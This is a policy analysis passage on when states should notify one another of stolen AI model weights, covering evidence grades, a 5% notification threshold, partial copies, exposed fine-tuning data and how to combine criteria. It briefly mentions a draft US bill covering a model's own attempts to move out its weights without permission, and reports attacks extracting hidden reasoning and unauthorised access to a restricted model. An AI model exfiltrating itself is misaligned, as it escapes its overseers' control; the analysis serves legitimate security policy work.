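Investigators can confirm an outside copy by comparing file fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from a file's contents and are the same for identical files. If the files differ, specialists can compare the weights directly or look for a mark that the developer placed in them. Similar answers from a suspect model and the stolen one are weaker evidence, because a model trained on the original's answers may also produce them.

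Evidence for the grades may not emerge in order. Police may find a copy on a seized machine even though the developer never noticed an intrusion, so officials should use the highest grade that the evidence supports. If an intruder could have opened the weight files and the company has no access records for that period, officials should grade the event as access. Otherwise a company that keeps poor records would seldom have to report anything.

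On this scale, Fireworks AI's first bulletin in October 2026 described at most a nearby intrusion. By 10 November, the company had confirmed access.

### The 5% threshold

Suppose that timely notice of a real theft saves *L* and that a false alarm costs *C*, in the same units. If the probability of theft is *p*, sending a notice saves *pL* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Officials should notify when the saving is larger:

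*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. At that threshold, states would send 20 false alarms for each real theft and break even. The threshold rises to 20% if *L* is four times *C* and falls to about 1% if *L* is 100 times *C*.

Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold model revisited* attributes it to Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

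To apply the rule, officials need a rough idea of how likely a theft is at each grade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators eventually learn the truth about 100 nearby intrusions, and that the intruder copied the weights in three of them. The logs contained evidence of access in those three cases and six others, and signs of transfer in the same three and one other. An official who knew only about the intrusion should have put the chance of theft at 3%. Evidence of access would have raised it to 33% (three in nine), and signs of transfer to 75% (three in four).

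With a threshold of 5%, access justifies a notice but a nearby intrusion does not. The result for the intrusion is sensitive to the ratio of *L* to *C*. If *L* were 50 times *C*, the threshold would be about 2% and the intrusion alone would be enough. The result for access is much less sensitive, because *L* would have to fall to twice *C* before the threshold reached 33%.

### What a notice saves and what a false alarm costs

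*L* is the harm that other states could prevent with a timely notice, minus what they would spend on preventing it, so it is smaller than the total harm from a theft. If a stolen model would do 1,000 units of damage and a notice would let governments prevent a net 2% of that, *L* is 20. *L* therefore depends on the model's dangerous skills, how soon the notice arrives, and whether the governments that receive it can use it, for example by getting hospitals and power companies to repair weak systems quickly.

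*C* includes the time foreign officials waste, the damage to the company's business, whatever the notice reveals about its defences, and any disruption to the investigation. A false alarm may also make governments slower to respond to the next notice.

States would estimate both quantities differently even if they agreed about the facts, because the sender bears most of *C* while the other states receive most of *L*. Suppose that *C* is 1 and falls entirely on the sender, and that *L* is 20, of which the sender gets 2. The group's threshold is 5%, but a sender that counts only its own gains and losses would wait until the probability reached 33%. The gap may be even wider between rivals, since a government may put no value on sparing its rival harm. It would then send notices mainly to receive them in return.

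Weather forecasters face a milder version of this problem. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, compared a tool used by Britain's Met Office with a rule based on explicit estimates of a typical user's losses. The Met Office tool issued fewer high-level warnings, so it may not suit people who are especially keen to avoid losses. The comparison covered only rainfall in Devon over two winters, but it is a good reason for states to agree on a common threshold rather than let each sender choose its own.

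### Grades instead of percentages

A treaty could state the threshold as a probability, but officials can rarely tell whether the chance of theft is 3% or 8%, and those reluctant to report would choose the lower figure.

States can agree on words more easily than on percentages, but they can still disagree about how much certainty the words require. In September 2026, US agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of Chinese companies' distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

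The Met Office tool avoids this by giving each word a range. According to Economou and colleagues, a likelihood below 20% is "very low", 20–40% is "low", 40–60% is "medium" and anything higher is "high". Those ranges would suit weight thefts badly, because a 5% threshold falls inside the lowest one. Officials would use "very low" for both a 2% chance, which does not justify a notice, and a 19% chance, which does.

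The evidence grades are a better basis for a treaty. Negotiators could do the arithmetic once, choose a grade, and leave officials to decide only whether the evidence meets its test. They might not have to agree on *L* and *C*. A government that favours a threshold of 3% and another that favours 25% could both accept access as the trigger if both think it indicates a theft about a third of the time.

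The disadvantage of a fixed grade is that it treats all cases of access alike, even when an employee opens a weight file by mistake the day after their permission expires. The treaty should let a company exclude such cases if it can show who opened the files and why, and that no copy left its control.

### Standards of belief in existing rules

The health regulations require notice of events that "may constitute" an international emergency. Officials usually know that people are ill, but not how serious the outbreak will become. With model weights, they may not even know whether a theft happened. A treaty that borrowed the word "may" without setting a minimum level of evidence would require states to report almost any intrusion, since almost any could turn out to be a theft.

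act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes part of the EU standard as "reasonable suspicion". In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) itself, that standard applies only to whether a model caused the breach, so for thefts the Code's definition of exfiltration is more useful. It covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, which suggests that opening the files is enough and that the company need not show that a copy left.

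The draft U.S. House of Representatives bill doesn't specify what probability counts as "knows, or reasonably believes". A company might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, a standard ten times as high as the 5% threshold. The bill also covers unauthorised access, which would limit the harm from that reading, because a developer that thinks theft unlikely must still report if it reasonably believes that someone opened the files.

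The European and American texts therefore require roughly the same level of certainty as the calculation does. However, they govern what companies tell their own authorities, and neither sets a threshold for telling a foreign government.

### Attempts that failed

A failed theft leaves no stolen copy for other governments to prepare for. They may still want to know how the thief got in, because developers in their own countries may have the same weakness. *L* is therefore smaller for a failed theft, and most of it consists of technical details that the victim will be reluctant to share.

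Governments are still interested in attempts, partly because there are so few known thefts to learn from. Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that in autumn 2026 the US congressman Ro Khanna asked five leading American companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights.

The draft US bill covers attempts that had a "credible prospect" of success. In a treaty, this could mean that the intruder reached the grade of nearby intrusion and that something other than the developer's own defences stopped them. That definition would cover a thief who had a working password and was caught only because an employee happened to be working late, but not one blocked by the developer's access controls, however determined they were.

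Officials must also be sure that an attempted theft failed. A company may call an intrusion an attempted theft only because it has found no sign of a transfer. If its traffic records are incomplete, the case is unresolved, and officials should grade it by the evidence like any other.

### A preliminary notice, an update and a way to withdraw

Evidence of access would be enough for a preliminary notice, and a full notice could wait for signs that the weights were transferred or that a copy exists outside the company. The preliminary notice needs only the approximate date, the evidence grade, a broad description of the model's dangerous capabilities, and any precautions the sender recommends. It can omit the company's name, the suspected thief and the method of entry.

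A shorter, preliminary notice also has a lower threshold. Suppose that a full notice does 1 unit of harm if it is wrong and prevents 20 units if it is right, while a preliminary notice does a quarter as much harm and prevents half as much. The threshold for the preliminary notice is then 0.25/(0.25 + 10), or about 2.4%, roughly half the threshold for a full one.

A message to the Canadian government in autumn 2026 had some features of such a notice. Asharq Al-Awsat, in *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية* (2026), reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI research organisation, told Canada that AI agents had tried and failed to break into the national library and archive. The researchers could not confirm that the agents were OpenAI's. Canada's cybersecurity agency could still investigate, and said there was no sign that anyone had compromised government systems. Early notice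 was easy in this case, though, because Transluce had no defences of its own to reveal.

Each preliminary notice should give a date for the next update, perhaps two weeks later, so that the sender must report even if it has made no progress. The Code of Practice requires a further report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved. The U.S. House bill requires one when new material information becomes available, so a company that learns nothing, or stops looking, doesn't have to send another.

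The form also needs a field for the notice's status: preliminary, confirmed, withdrawn or closed without an answer. Without it, a foreign official may mistake a first notice for a final one and respond far too strongly, or discard the later correction as a duplicate. As act legal points out, one would expect such a field in the European Commission's template for serious incidents, which also has several stages of reporting.

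The sender should have to give an innocent explanation to withdraw a notice, such as a scheduled backup that looked like an intruder opening files. A lack of further evidence should not be enough. Withdrawals would be common. In the invented example, six of the nine cases of access were not thefts, so states would withdraw two-thirds of these notices if the investigations went well. The treaty should describe this as normal and say that sending a notice is not an admission of fault, as the European Commission has said about companies' incident reports.

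### When the clock starts

A state's deadline under the health regulations starts with its assessment. A company's deadline under the draft US bill starts with its reasonable belief, and under the Code of Practice the deadline does not start until the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

All these starting points depend on somebody reaching a conclusion, which encourages slow investigation. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers are usually the first to see the danger and have the least incentive to report it. If the reporting clock had started with confirmed access, it would not have been running for most of the five weeks after Fireworks discovered the misused credentials. If it had started with that discovery, Fireworks would have had to report while it still believed that its models were untouched.

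A better starting point is the moment the company first holds a record that meets the test for access, whether or not a manager has read it. An automatic alert would count, as would a message from an outside researcher or the police. The company would have one deadline for telling its government, and the government would have another for assessing the report and notifying other states. Treaty drafters should also require companies to preserve their logs from the first sign of a nearby intrusion, because this evidence is scattered and easily overwritten.

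### Cases that nobody settles

Some investigations will never establish whether the weights were stolen. The Code of Practice treats an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the risk. That is sensible for a faulty product, but a company that has changed every password may still not know whether someone abroad has its weights. Other states would be wrong to assume the danger has passed because the incident is officially resolved.

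The health regulations' rules on temporary recommendations, which are WHO's advice to states during an emergency, are a more useful precedent. Under Article 15, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), these recommendations expire automatically after three months unless WHO extends them, for up to three months at a time. A preliminary notice could work the same way. When it expired, the sender would have to extend it, confirm it, withdraw it, or close it as unresolved and record the last evidence grade. If a copy surfaced later, the sender would reopen the case.

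Closing a case that is still unsettled after a year often carries limited risk, because open-weight models usually catch up within months and anyone can download them. The sender should keep the case under review for longer if the model has a lasting lead in one dangerous skill.

### The case for waiting

Alarm fatigue is probably the most familiar objection to notifying on suspicion. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work through the fable with modern prices. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each if they stay away. The villagers lose the $60 whether or not there is a wolf, so they should respond when the chance of a wolf is at least $60 divided by $600, or 10%. They should tolerate up to nine false alarms for each wolf, but they stopped coming after two or three.

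If people respond less often when many warnings are false, it can be better to warn less often. In Roulston and Smith's model, when a response costs 1% of the possible loss, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning can rise from 1% to about 30%, which cuts the average cost by more than half. This happens when confident warnings are common and people are only moderately impatient. When confident warnings are rare and people are very impatient, a higher threshold reduces the cost by less than 5%, because people ignore most warnings anyway.

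Confirmed weight thefts are rare, so the second case is probably closer, and states would gain little by waiting for stronger evidence. The model isn't conclusive, because Roulston and Smith assumed how false alarms affect people's responses and acknowledged that the real relationship is poorly understood. People may also keep trusting warnings if they understand why an alarm was false, which is another reason to explain each withdrawal.

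Investigators may also want to wait because they are watching an intruder who does not know that anyone has noticed, and a notice to twenty governments is likely to leak. Leaving out the method of entry helps, but not if one of those governments is behind the theft, since it would learn from the notice that the victim has discovered it. The treaty could allow a postponement of perhaps a week if a senior official records that a notice would endanger a specific operation. An open-ended exemption would be a mistake, because investigators could claim it in most cases and the thief can use the model in the meantime.

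Finally, companies would suffer reputational harm from reports of thefts that never happened. Customers may leave a developer they believe has lost its weights, and withdrawing the report later may not bring them back. Confidential handling reduces the risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, incident reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and would keep their protection as trade secrets. Omitting the company's name from a preliminary notice gives limited protection, because only a handful of developers have models worth warning other governments about, and a rival's intelligence service could probably guess which one it was.

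## Do partial weights or exposed fine-tuning data count?

When Fireworks AI confirmed that someone had accessed "incomplete" weights, foreign officials could not tell whether a thief would have a working model, one that needed some repair, or a useless fragment. The same uncertainty arises when intruders take a developer's fine-tuning data but no weights.

### What a partial copy can be

Developers split large models into many files. A developer might store a one-terabyte model with 500 billion weights, for example, as 200 files of five gigabytes each. The model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. A single file typically holds only a few layers, so someone with half the files has only half the steps, and those won't work half as well as the full model.

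A partial copy can also be a checkpoint, which the developer saves during training so that a fault doesn't mean starting over. A checkpoint has all its files and will run, but how well it runs depends on how much training was complete. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides training into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from enormous datasets, and post-training, which refines the model. A checkpoint from the end of pre-training has most of the finished model's knowledge but is much worse at following instructions.

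A reduced-precision copy contains every weight but stores each one with fewer digits. At half a byte per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up 250 gigabytes. Companies often run their own models this way because it is cheaper.

The smallest kind of partial copy is an add-on, a set of extra weights that a developer trains for one task and attaches to an existing model. It may be less than 1% of that model's size, and it is useless without that model.

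### Share of bytes or ability to run

The share of the model's bytes that the thief took is a poor guide to what the thief can do, as the hypothetical 500-billion-weight model shows. It would be the simplest test of completeness, though, because officials could calculate it from a list of files and would nearly always agree on the result.

| What the thief has | Share of the model's bytes | Can the thief run it? |
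|---|---|---|
| 190 of the 200 files | 95% | Not without replacing the missing ten |
| The last checkpoint before training ended | 100% | Yes |
| A checkpoint from the first week of training | 100% | Yes, but the answers are poor |
| A reduced-precision copy | 25% | Yes |
| An add-on for an open-weight model | Under 1% | Yes, after a free download |

A threshold of 50% by volume would require states to report the nearly worthless early checkpoint but not the reduced-precision copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) finds that a much smaller copy can keep most of a model's ability, so volume is a poor measure of how serious a theft is.

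A functional test would classify material by what the holder could do with it. Material is usable if the holder can run it, alone or with freely available additions, and get the abilities that made the model worth reporting. It is repairable if the holder could restore those abilities for far less than the cost of training the model, and unusable otherwise.

States would have to put a figure on "far less", perhaps 10% of the training cost. If a model cost $500 million to train, a fragment that needs $20 million of further work would be repairable, and one that needs $200 million would not. A percentage alone would set the limit too high for very expensive models. For a $2 billion model, a fragment that needs $200 million of work would count as repairable, even if someone could bring an open-weight model up to the same level for $30 million. To count, the repair should therefore also cost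 less than the cheapest other route to the same abilities.

There is little public evidence on what it would take to repair an incomplete copy of a model's weights. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial theft is "far less valuable" than a full one, and they count a theft as failed if the defender detects it before it finishes. These assumptions are reasonable in a study of how long a single theft takes, but they don't establish that stealing 190 files out of 200 is harmless.

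The main weakness of the functional test is that two engineers could disagree about whether a fragment is repairable, and a government with 48 hours to assess a theft can't wait for them to settle it. Developers could do most of the assessment beforehand by testing how their models perform with parts missing and entering the results in the confidential register alongside the capability tests. For untested material, officials would need a list of default levels. If a company can't establish which files an intruder opened, officials should assume the intruder opened every file the account could reach.

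### The definition in the draft US bill

The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines weights by function, as parameters, numerical values or other internal artifacts "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". A reduced-precision copy clearly qualifies, because its holder can operate the model.

It is less clear whether 190 of the 200 files would qualify. The developer could argue that the 190 files are not "sufficient", since the model won't run without the other ten. A regulator could reply that even complete weights are not sufficient without software and hardware, so "sufficient" must allow for some extra effort. The bill doesn't specify how much.

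Whether checkpoints count is uncertain for a different reason. The Secretary of Commerce would designate particular models, and a developer might argue that a half-trained version is a different model from the designated one. "Substantially reproduce" probably covers a late checkpoint, but it is unclear whether it covers one from the end of pre-training.

The definition may matter less than these examples suggest, because the bill also covers attempted theft. Someone who leaves with 190 of 200 files has usually tried to take all of them, so the developer would have to report the attempt anyway. The definition matters most when the intruder reaches a place that holds only part of a model, as may have happened at Fireworks.

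The bill also treats people and AI models differently. Its wording on theft by people mentions only weights, but it covers a model's own attempts to move out weights "or related model artifacts" without permission. If those artifacts include fine-tuning data, the bill would require a report when a model tries to take its training examples but not when a person steals them. The Secretary could use regulation to add a new category of reportable event that removes this difference.

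Treaty drafters could avoid most of these arguments by covering any material that, alone or combined with anything else the holder could obtain, is enough to run a model or to restore it for less than an agreed cost. They should also name checkpoints and add-ons.

### Two thefts that add up

Suppose that in March a thief copies files 1 to 120 of the model's 200, and in September somebody copies files 81 to 200 from a different data centre. Each theft takes 60% of the files, and officials who look at only one may well call the stolen files unusable, but the two thefts together cover the whole model.

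Adding up the percentages would not solve this. If the September thief had copied files 1 to 120 again, the shares would still total 120%, but the thieves would lack 80 files. The test therefore requires a record, for each version of a model, of which parts may already be outside the owner's control. The record should include material that is harmless only for now. For example, an encrypted copy is unusable until someone steals the key, and that second theft may involve only a few dozen bytes.

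Officials will seldom know whether the same person holds both parts, or whether one thief could buy the other's part. But if both parts definitely left the company, a 5% chance that someone ends up with both meets the 5% threshold for a notice.

Existing proposals do little to connect a theft with earlier ones. Under the 30-day limit in Gomez and colleagues' flowchart, the thefts in March and September would count as unrelated even if they shared a technical cause. The House bill requires supplemental reports about activity that is already reportable, but if the first theft had been too small to report, the developer would have no earlier report to supplement.

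The developer is best placed to keep the record because it knows how its model's files fit together, but it would need every company that stores the model to report losses to it. Otherwise, if files were stolen from two data centres in different countries, each government would know about only one of the thefts. States could delete an entry once open-weight models match the developer's model in every dangerous skill.

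### What fine-tuning data contains

Demonstrations, the simplest kind of fine-tuning data, each pair a request with a good answer. Preference ratings record which of two answers a person or another model judged better. Reasoning traces are the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Training tasks are problems with an automatic check, such as a faulty program and a test of whether the model has fixed it. Hazardous-topic material is questions and answers about subjects such as weapons. Developers may use this material to teach a model what to refuse and to test whether it does.

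The functional test still applies to exposed fine-tuning data, even though the data can't run by itself, because anyone can download an open-weight base model and train it on the data. Officials would ask how close the resulting model could come to the developer's own.

Reasoning traces are probably the most sought-after kind of fine-tuning data. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, companies usually hide their models' full reasoning from users, and this reasoning is a prime target for people who want to copy the models. Hazardous-topic material is a separate problem because an expert's detailed answer about a pathogen could help a reader who never trains a model. Rules on dangerous technical information suit such material better than a test for stolen weights.

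### How much ability the data can pass on

A small amount of training data can measurably improve a model. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a base model that improved on all four benchmarks after training on only 1,250 examples. A separate model reconstructed the reasoning in those examples from another model's visible answers, and the 1,250 examples don't include the data used to train that separate model. The reconstructed reasoning also worked better than the visible answers alone. Someone who steals only answers may therefore be able to produce the reasoning, which makes the distinction between demonstrations and reasoning traces less clear.

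The usefulness of fine-tuning data also depends on its source. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), very small models learned to write summaries from the output of larger "teacher" models. Training on data from a reasoning model raised their scores by about 19 points, while data from a non-reasoning model of the same size added almost nothing.

Even data from a strong model can be poor training data if it is in the wrong form. *TraceForge* (2026) compared two training sets that contained the same answers from the same model but different written reasoning. Models trained on one set scored about 59% and 60% on two coding tests, while those trained on the other scored about 4% and 7%. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on cyber models, found that fairly small open-weight models learned reliably from detailed reasoning traces, but that models with fewer than about 300 billion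 weights did not learn reliably from the strongest models' terse traces. An official could not predict these results from the size of a stolen dataset.

The most relevant evidence on dangerous skills comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. OpenAI trained two versions of one pretrained model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other from what users normally see, including summaries of that reasoning.

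After the initial fine-tuning, the version that learned from exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after further training, this advantage persisted when the models could use more computing power to answer. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) adds that the advantage held only at the highest level tested, and that the other version did better at lower levels.

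Training on the exact reasoning therefore seems to add some cyber ability, but someone who collects ordinary visible output may get much of the benefit without breaking in. The study measured only the difference between the two kinds of data, not how close either version came to the original model. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in showing that its hidden reasoning deserves protection.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carrying a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller models. This limit is only partly reassuring, because a single skill may make a stolen model dangerous.

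### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor is an American company that hires specialists such as doctors and lawyers to create and rate training material. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a single breach there could expose data from several leading developers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that foundation model developers provided about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026.

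On 30 March 2026 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to The Next Web (2026), court filings and the hackers' own claims describe 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The theft could also have included training data, even though these items account for the whole four terabytes, because training data in text form takes up very little space. Five thousand examples of 20 kilobytes each come to 100 megabytes, or 0.0025% of the total, which is too small to show up in the rounded figures.

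Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* cites a Fortune report that the hackers may have accessed datasets that Mercor's clients use. Mercor had not commented on that or confirmed the leak's size or authenticity. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July.

Kannegieter argues in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that governments should help protect companies like Mercor because specialist data is an important part of the American lead in AI. The hackers were allegedly asking $1 million for the data, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. He acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much training data leaked, so the comparison gives at most a rough idea of what such data can be worth.

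The leak at Mercor, a supplier, also helped outsiders reach one of the most closely restricted models, an effect that no measure of training data would have captured. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview using a contractor's credentials and information from the leak. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, but its access is a good reason to record supplier leaks even when they don't justify a notice.

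Like Fireworks, Mercor would probably have had no duty to report its breach under the draft US bill.

### Should exposed data trigger a notice?

The strongest reason to notify other states about stolen data is the time and money it can save a competitor. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) claims that companies develop their own models significantly faster and at lower cost when they train on American models' output. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies dispute DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data the company got through distillation.

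Thieves may also have more reason to steal stored reasoning traces as extracting them through a model's normal interface gets harder. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those figures hold outside the company, a developer's storage will become one of the few sources of exact traces.

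But much similar data is available without theft. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists several collections of reasoning traces, including OpenThoughts and s1K, and explains that smaller models can acquire strong reasoning ability from such data. Foreign buyers also purchase logs of other people's conversations with leading models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor itself hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients. It would be strange for Washington to warn Beijing about a stolen dataset when Chinese companies might soon buy comparable material from the same supplier, although a warning might make sense for the confidential datasets that Mercor makes for particular developers.

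A more practical objection is that a duty to report stolen data would produce false alarms. Training data passes through more companies than weights do, so leaks are probably much more common, and few would give anyone a dangerous model. Other governments could do little with the warning, because the thief would still have to choose a base model and train it, and the result might perform poorly. The duty would also draw the US-China channel into the dispute over distillation. According to The Straits Times, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, and made no concrete commitment to restrict it.

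Exposed fine-tuning data should make a weight breach more serious but should not, as a rule, trigger a notice by itself. Suppose that in May a thief steals a checkpoint saved at the end of pre-training, and in August a supplier loses control of the fine-tuning data for the same model. At first the checkpoint counts as repairable, because the thief still has to find or create suitable data. After August the thief may have the developer's own data, so officials should reclassify the checkpoint as usable. This needs no special rule, because the functional test already covers what the holder could do with everything they may have.

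There should be one exception. If a developer has already found that an open-weight model trained on the developer's reasoning traces reaches the treaty's capability threshold, the traces should count as repairable material even if no weights were stolen. Few datasets would qualify, and developers should not have to train dangerous models to check whether theirs do.

The table gives default levels, which a developer's own test results could override. Each level measures only how complete the material is, so a theft matters only if the model is also capable enough.

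| Material | Default level | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| All files, at full or reduced precision | Usable | Tests show that the copy has lost the dangerous abilities |
| Checkpoint from late in post-training | Usable | The same |
| Checkpoint from the end of pre-training | Repairable | Usable if the fine-tuning data is also exposed |
| Checkpoint from early in pre-training | Unusable | Tests show that it already has a dangerous ability |
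| Most of the files | Repairable | Usable if earlier thefts supply the rest; unusable if repairs cost too much |
| A few of the files | Unusable | Earlier thefts supply most or all of the rest |
| Encrypted files without the key | Unusable | Usable if the key is also exposed |
| Add-on for an open-weight model | Usable | Tests show that the combination has no dangerous ability |
| Add-on for a closed model | Unusable | Usable if that model's weights are also exposed |
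| Reasoning traces | Unusable | Repairable if an open-weight model trained on them reaches the capability threshold |
| Demonstrations, preference ratings or training tasks | Unusable | May raise the level of a stolen checkpoint |
| Hazardous-topic material | Unusable as part of a model | Rules on dangerous information may apply separately |

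## How should the criteria be combined?

Suppose a thief publishes every file of a two-year-old closed model, and open-weight models already match it in every dangerous skill. The copy is complete and nobody doubts the theft, but a warning would hardly help other governments. Whether officials must report the theft to them depends on how the rule combines the criteria of capability, completeness, evidence and exposed fine-tuning data.

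| Rule | When officials must notify | Result for the old model |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of four | The event meets at least two criteria | Notify, because the copy is complete and the theft is proven |
| Always-notify list | The event is on the list | No notice, if states have taken the model off the list |
| Points total | The grades add up to a fixed total | Notify, if high grades for completeness and evidence reach the total |
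| Gates | The event meets every required criterion | No notice, because the model fails on capability |

A list of thefts that states must always report can't be the whole test, because it covers only the thefts that negotiators thought of. It makes sense to require a minimum level of capability, completeness and evidence before a state must report a theft. It doesn't make sense to require that the thief also took the fine-tuning data, since a thief who has a finished model doesn't need it.

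### Can one criterion make up for another?

In the health regulations, the four criteria can partly substitute for one another because each is a separate sign that an outbreak may become an emergency. An outbreak that looks mild at first is still worrying if the disease is unknown and has crossed a border, because outbreaks that aren't serious at first often become serious later.

Capability, completeness and evidence work differently. The expected saving from a notice is roughly

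*p* × *u* × *G*,

where *p* is the chance that someone took the files, *u* is the share of the model's abilities they could use, and *G* is the harm a notice could prevent if the thief had the whole model. For the old model, *p* and *u* are both 1 but *G* is close to zero, so the saving is close to zero too. Stronger proof wouldn't change that. The same is true of a certain theft of useless files, or of a dangerous model that nobody has touched.

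All three factors must be above zero, but beyond that, a higher value of one can partly make up for a lower value of another. For example, a one-in-three chance that someone has a model with a *G* of 40 comes to about 13 units, nearly as much as a three-in-four chance with a *G* of 20, which comes to 15.

The contrast with disease is also weaker than it looks, because an event must meet every requirement in the definition of an international health emergency to count as one. States can screen for these emergencies with the looser any-two rule partly because WHO staff sort through the notices afterwards. Two rival states have no shared staff to do this, which is another reason not to copy the rule.

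A "no" on evidence can also be temporary. Investigators may find a transfer next week, so the case needs a date for reassessment. Officials can often close a case that fails on capability, because an old model will not become more capable during the investigation.

### What a points total adds

Points let officials record how fully a theft meets each criterion, which yes-or-no questions cannot do. The flowchart that Gomez and colleagues tested has no way to add up moderate harms, for example. Two of their incidents, the deepfakes made with Grok and the psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level 3 of 5 in several categories, but the flowchart treats each category separately.

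Points can represent the multiplication above, because multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. This works if each extra point multiplies the saving by about the same amount. But zero has no logarithm, so a grade of 0 on any criterion has to rule out notification rather than just lower the total. If officials grade three criteria 0, 1 or 2 and notify whenever the total reaches four, the old model scores 0 + 2 + 2 and wrongly qualifies.

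Software security has long used a points system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight answers about a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use it at work. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before. Most participants thought CVSS was inconsistent but still found it useful.

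A score also leaves open what to do about the flaw. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) contrasts CVSS in this respect with an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses has four questions, and the answers lead to one of four labels that recommend an action. A test for stolen weights should also recommend an action, because a foreign ministry can't do much with a score alone.

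### How the EU's financial rules combine criteria

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affected critical services and meets one of two further conditions. Either an intruder gained malicious access that may result in data losses, or the incident meets at least two of six thresholds.

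| Criterion | What meets the threshold (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the clients using the service; over 100,000 clients; over 30% of the financial counterparts involved; over 10% of average daily transactions, by number or value; any client or counterpart of particular importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints; a likely breach of regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
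| Duration | Over 24 hours in total, or over two hours' downtime for systems that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two member states |
| Data losses | An effect on the data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Over €100,000, actual or likely |

The Commission combined the criteria because they are interdependent, and it gave more prominence to those closest to the legal definition of a major incident. This is similar to requiring a weight theft to meet the capability criterion, then adding up the answers to the other criteria.

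Pairing a percentage with an absolute number is also worth copying. Without the threshold of 100,000 clients, a bank with five million customers could ignore an outage that affected 400,000 of them, since that is only 8%. If a firm can't count the affected clients, it must estimate the number from comparable periods.

Gomez and colleagues see DORA as a middle way between vague legal terms and California's very high thresholds for catastrophic risk. But DORA's numerical thresholds still leave some ambiguity. Under the regulation's introduction, malicious access must always be reported if it reaches systems supporting critical functions, while the operative articles refer more broadly to a firm's network and information systems. Two compliance officers could therefore disagree about whether to report an intruder who reached only the marketing department's email.

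The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in the first year, about 0.18 per firm, after excluding some 15% that lacked a final report in time. Most qualified because of their duration or the number of clients and transactions affected. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. The authorities suggest that firms contained the problems quickly. Another possible explanation is that the thresholds are low, since an outage of just over two hours that affects clients in two countries is enough to qualify.

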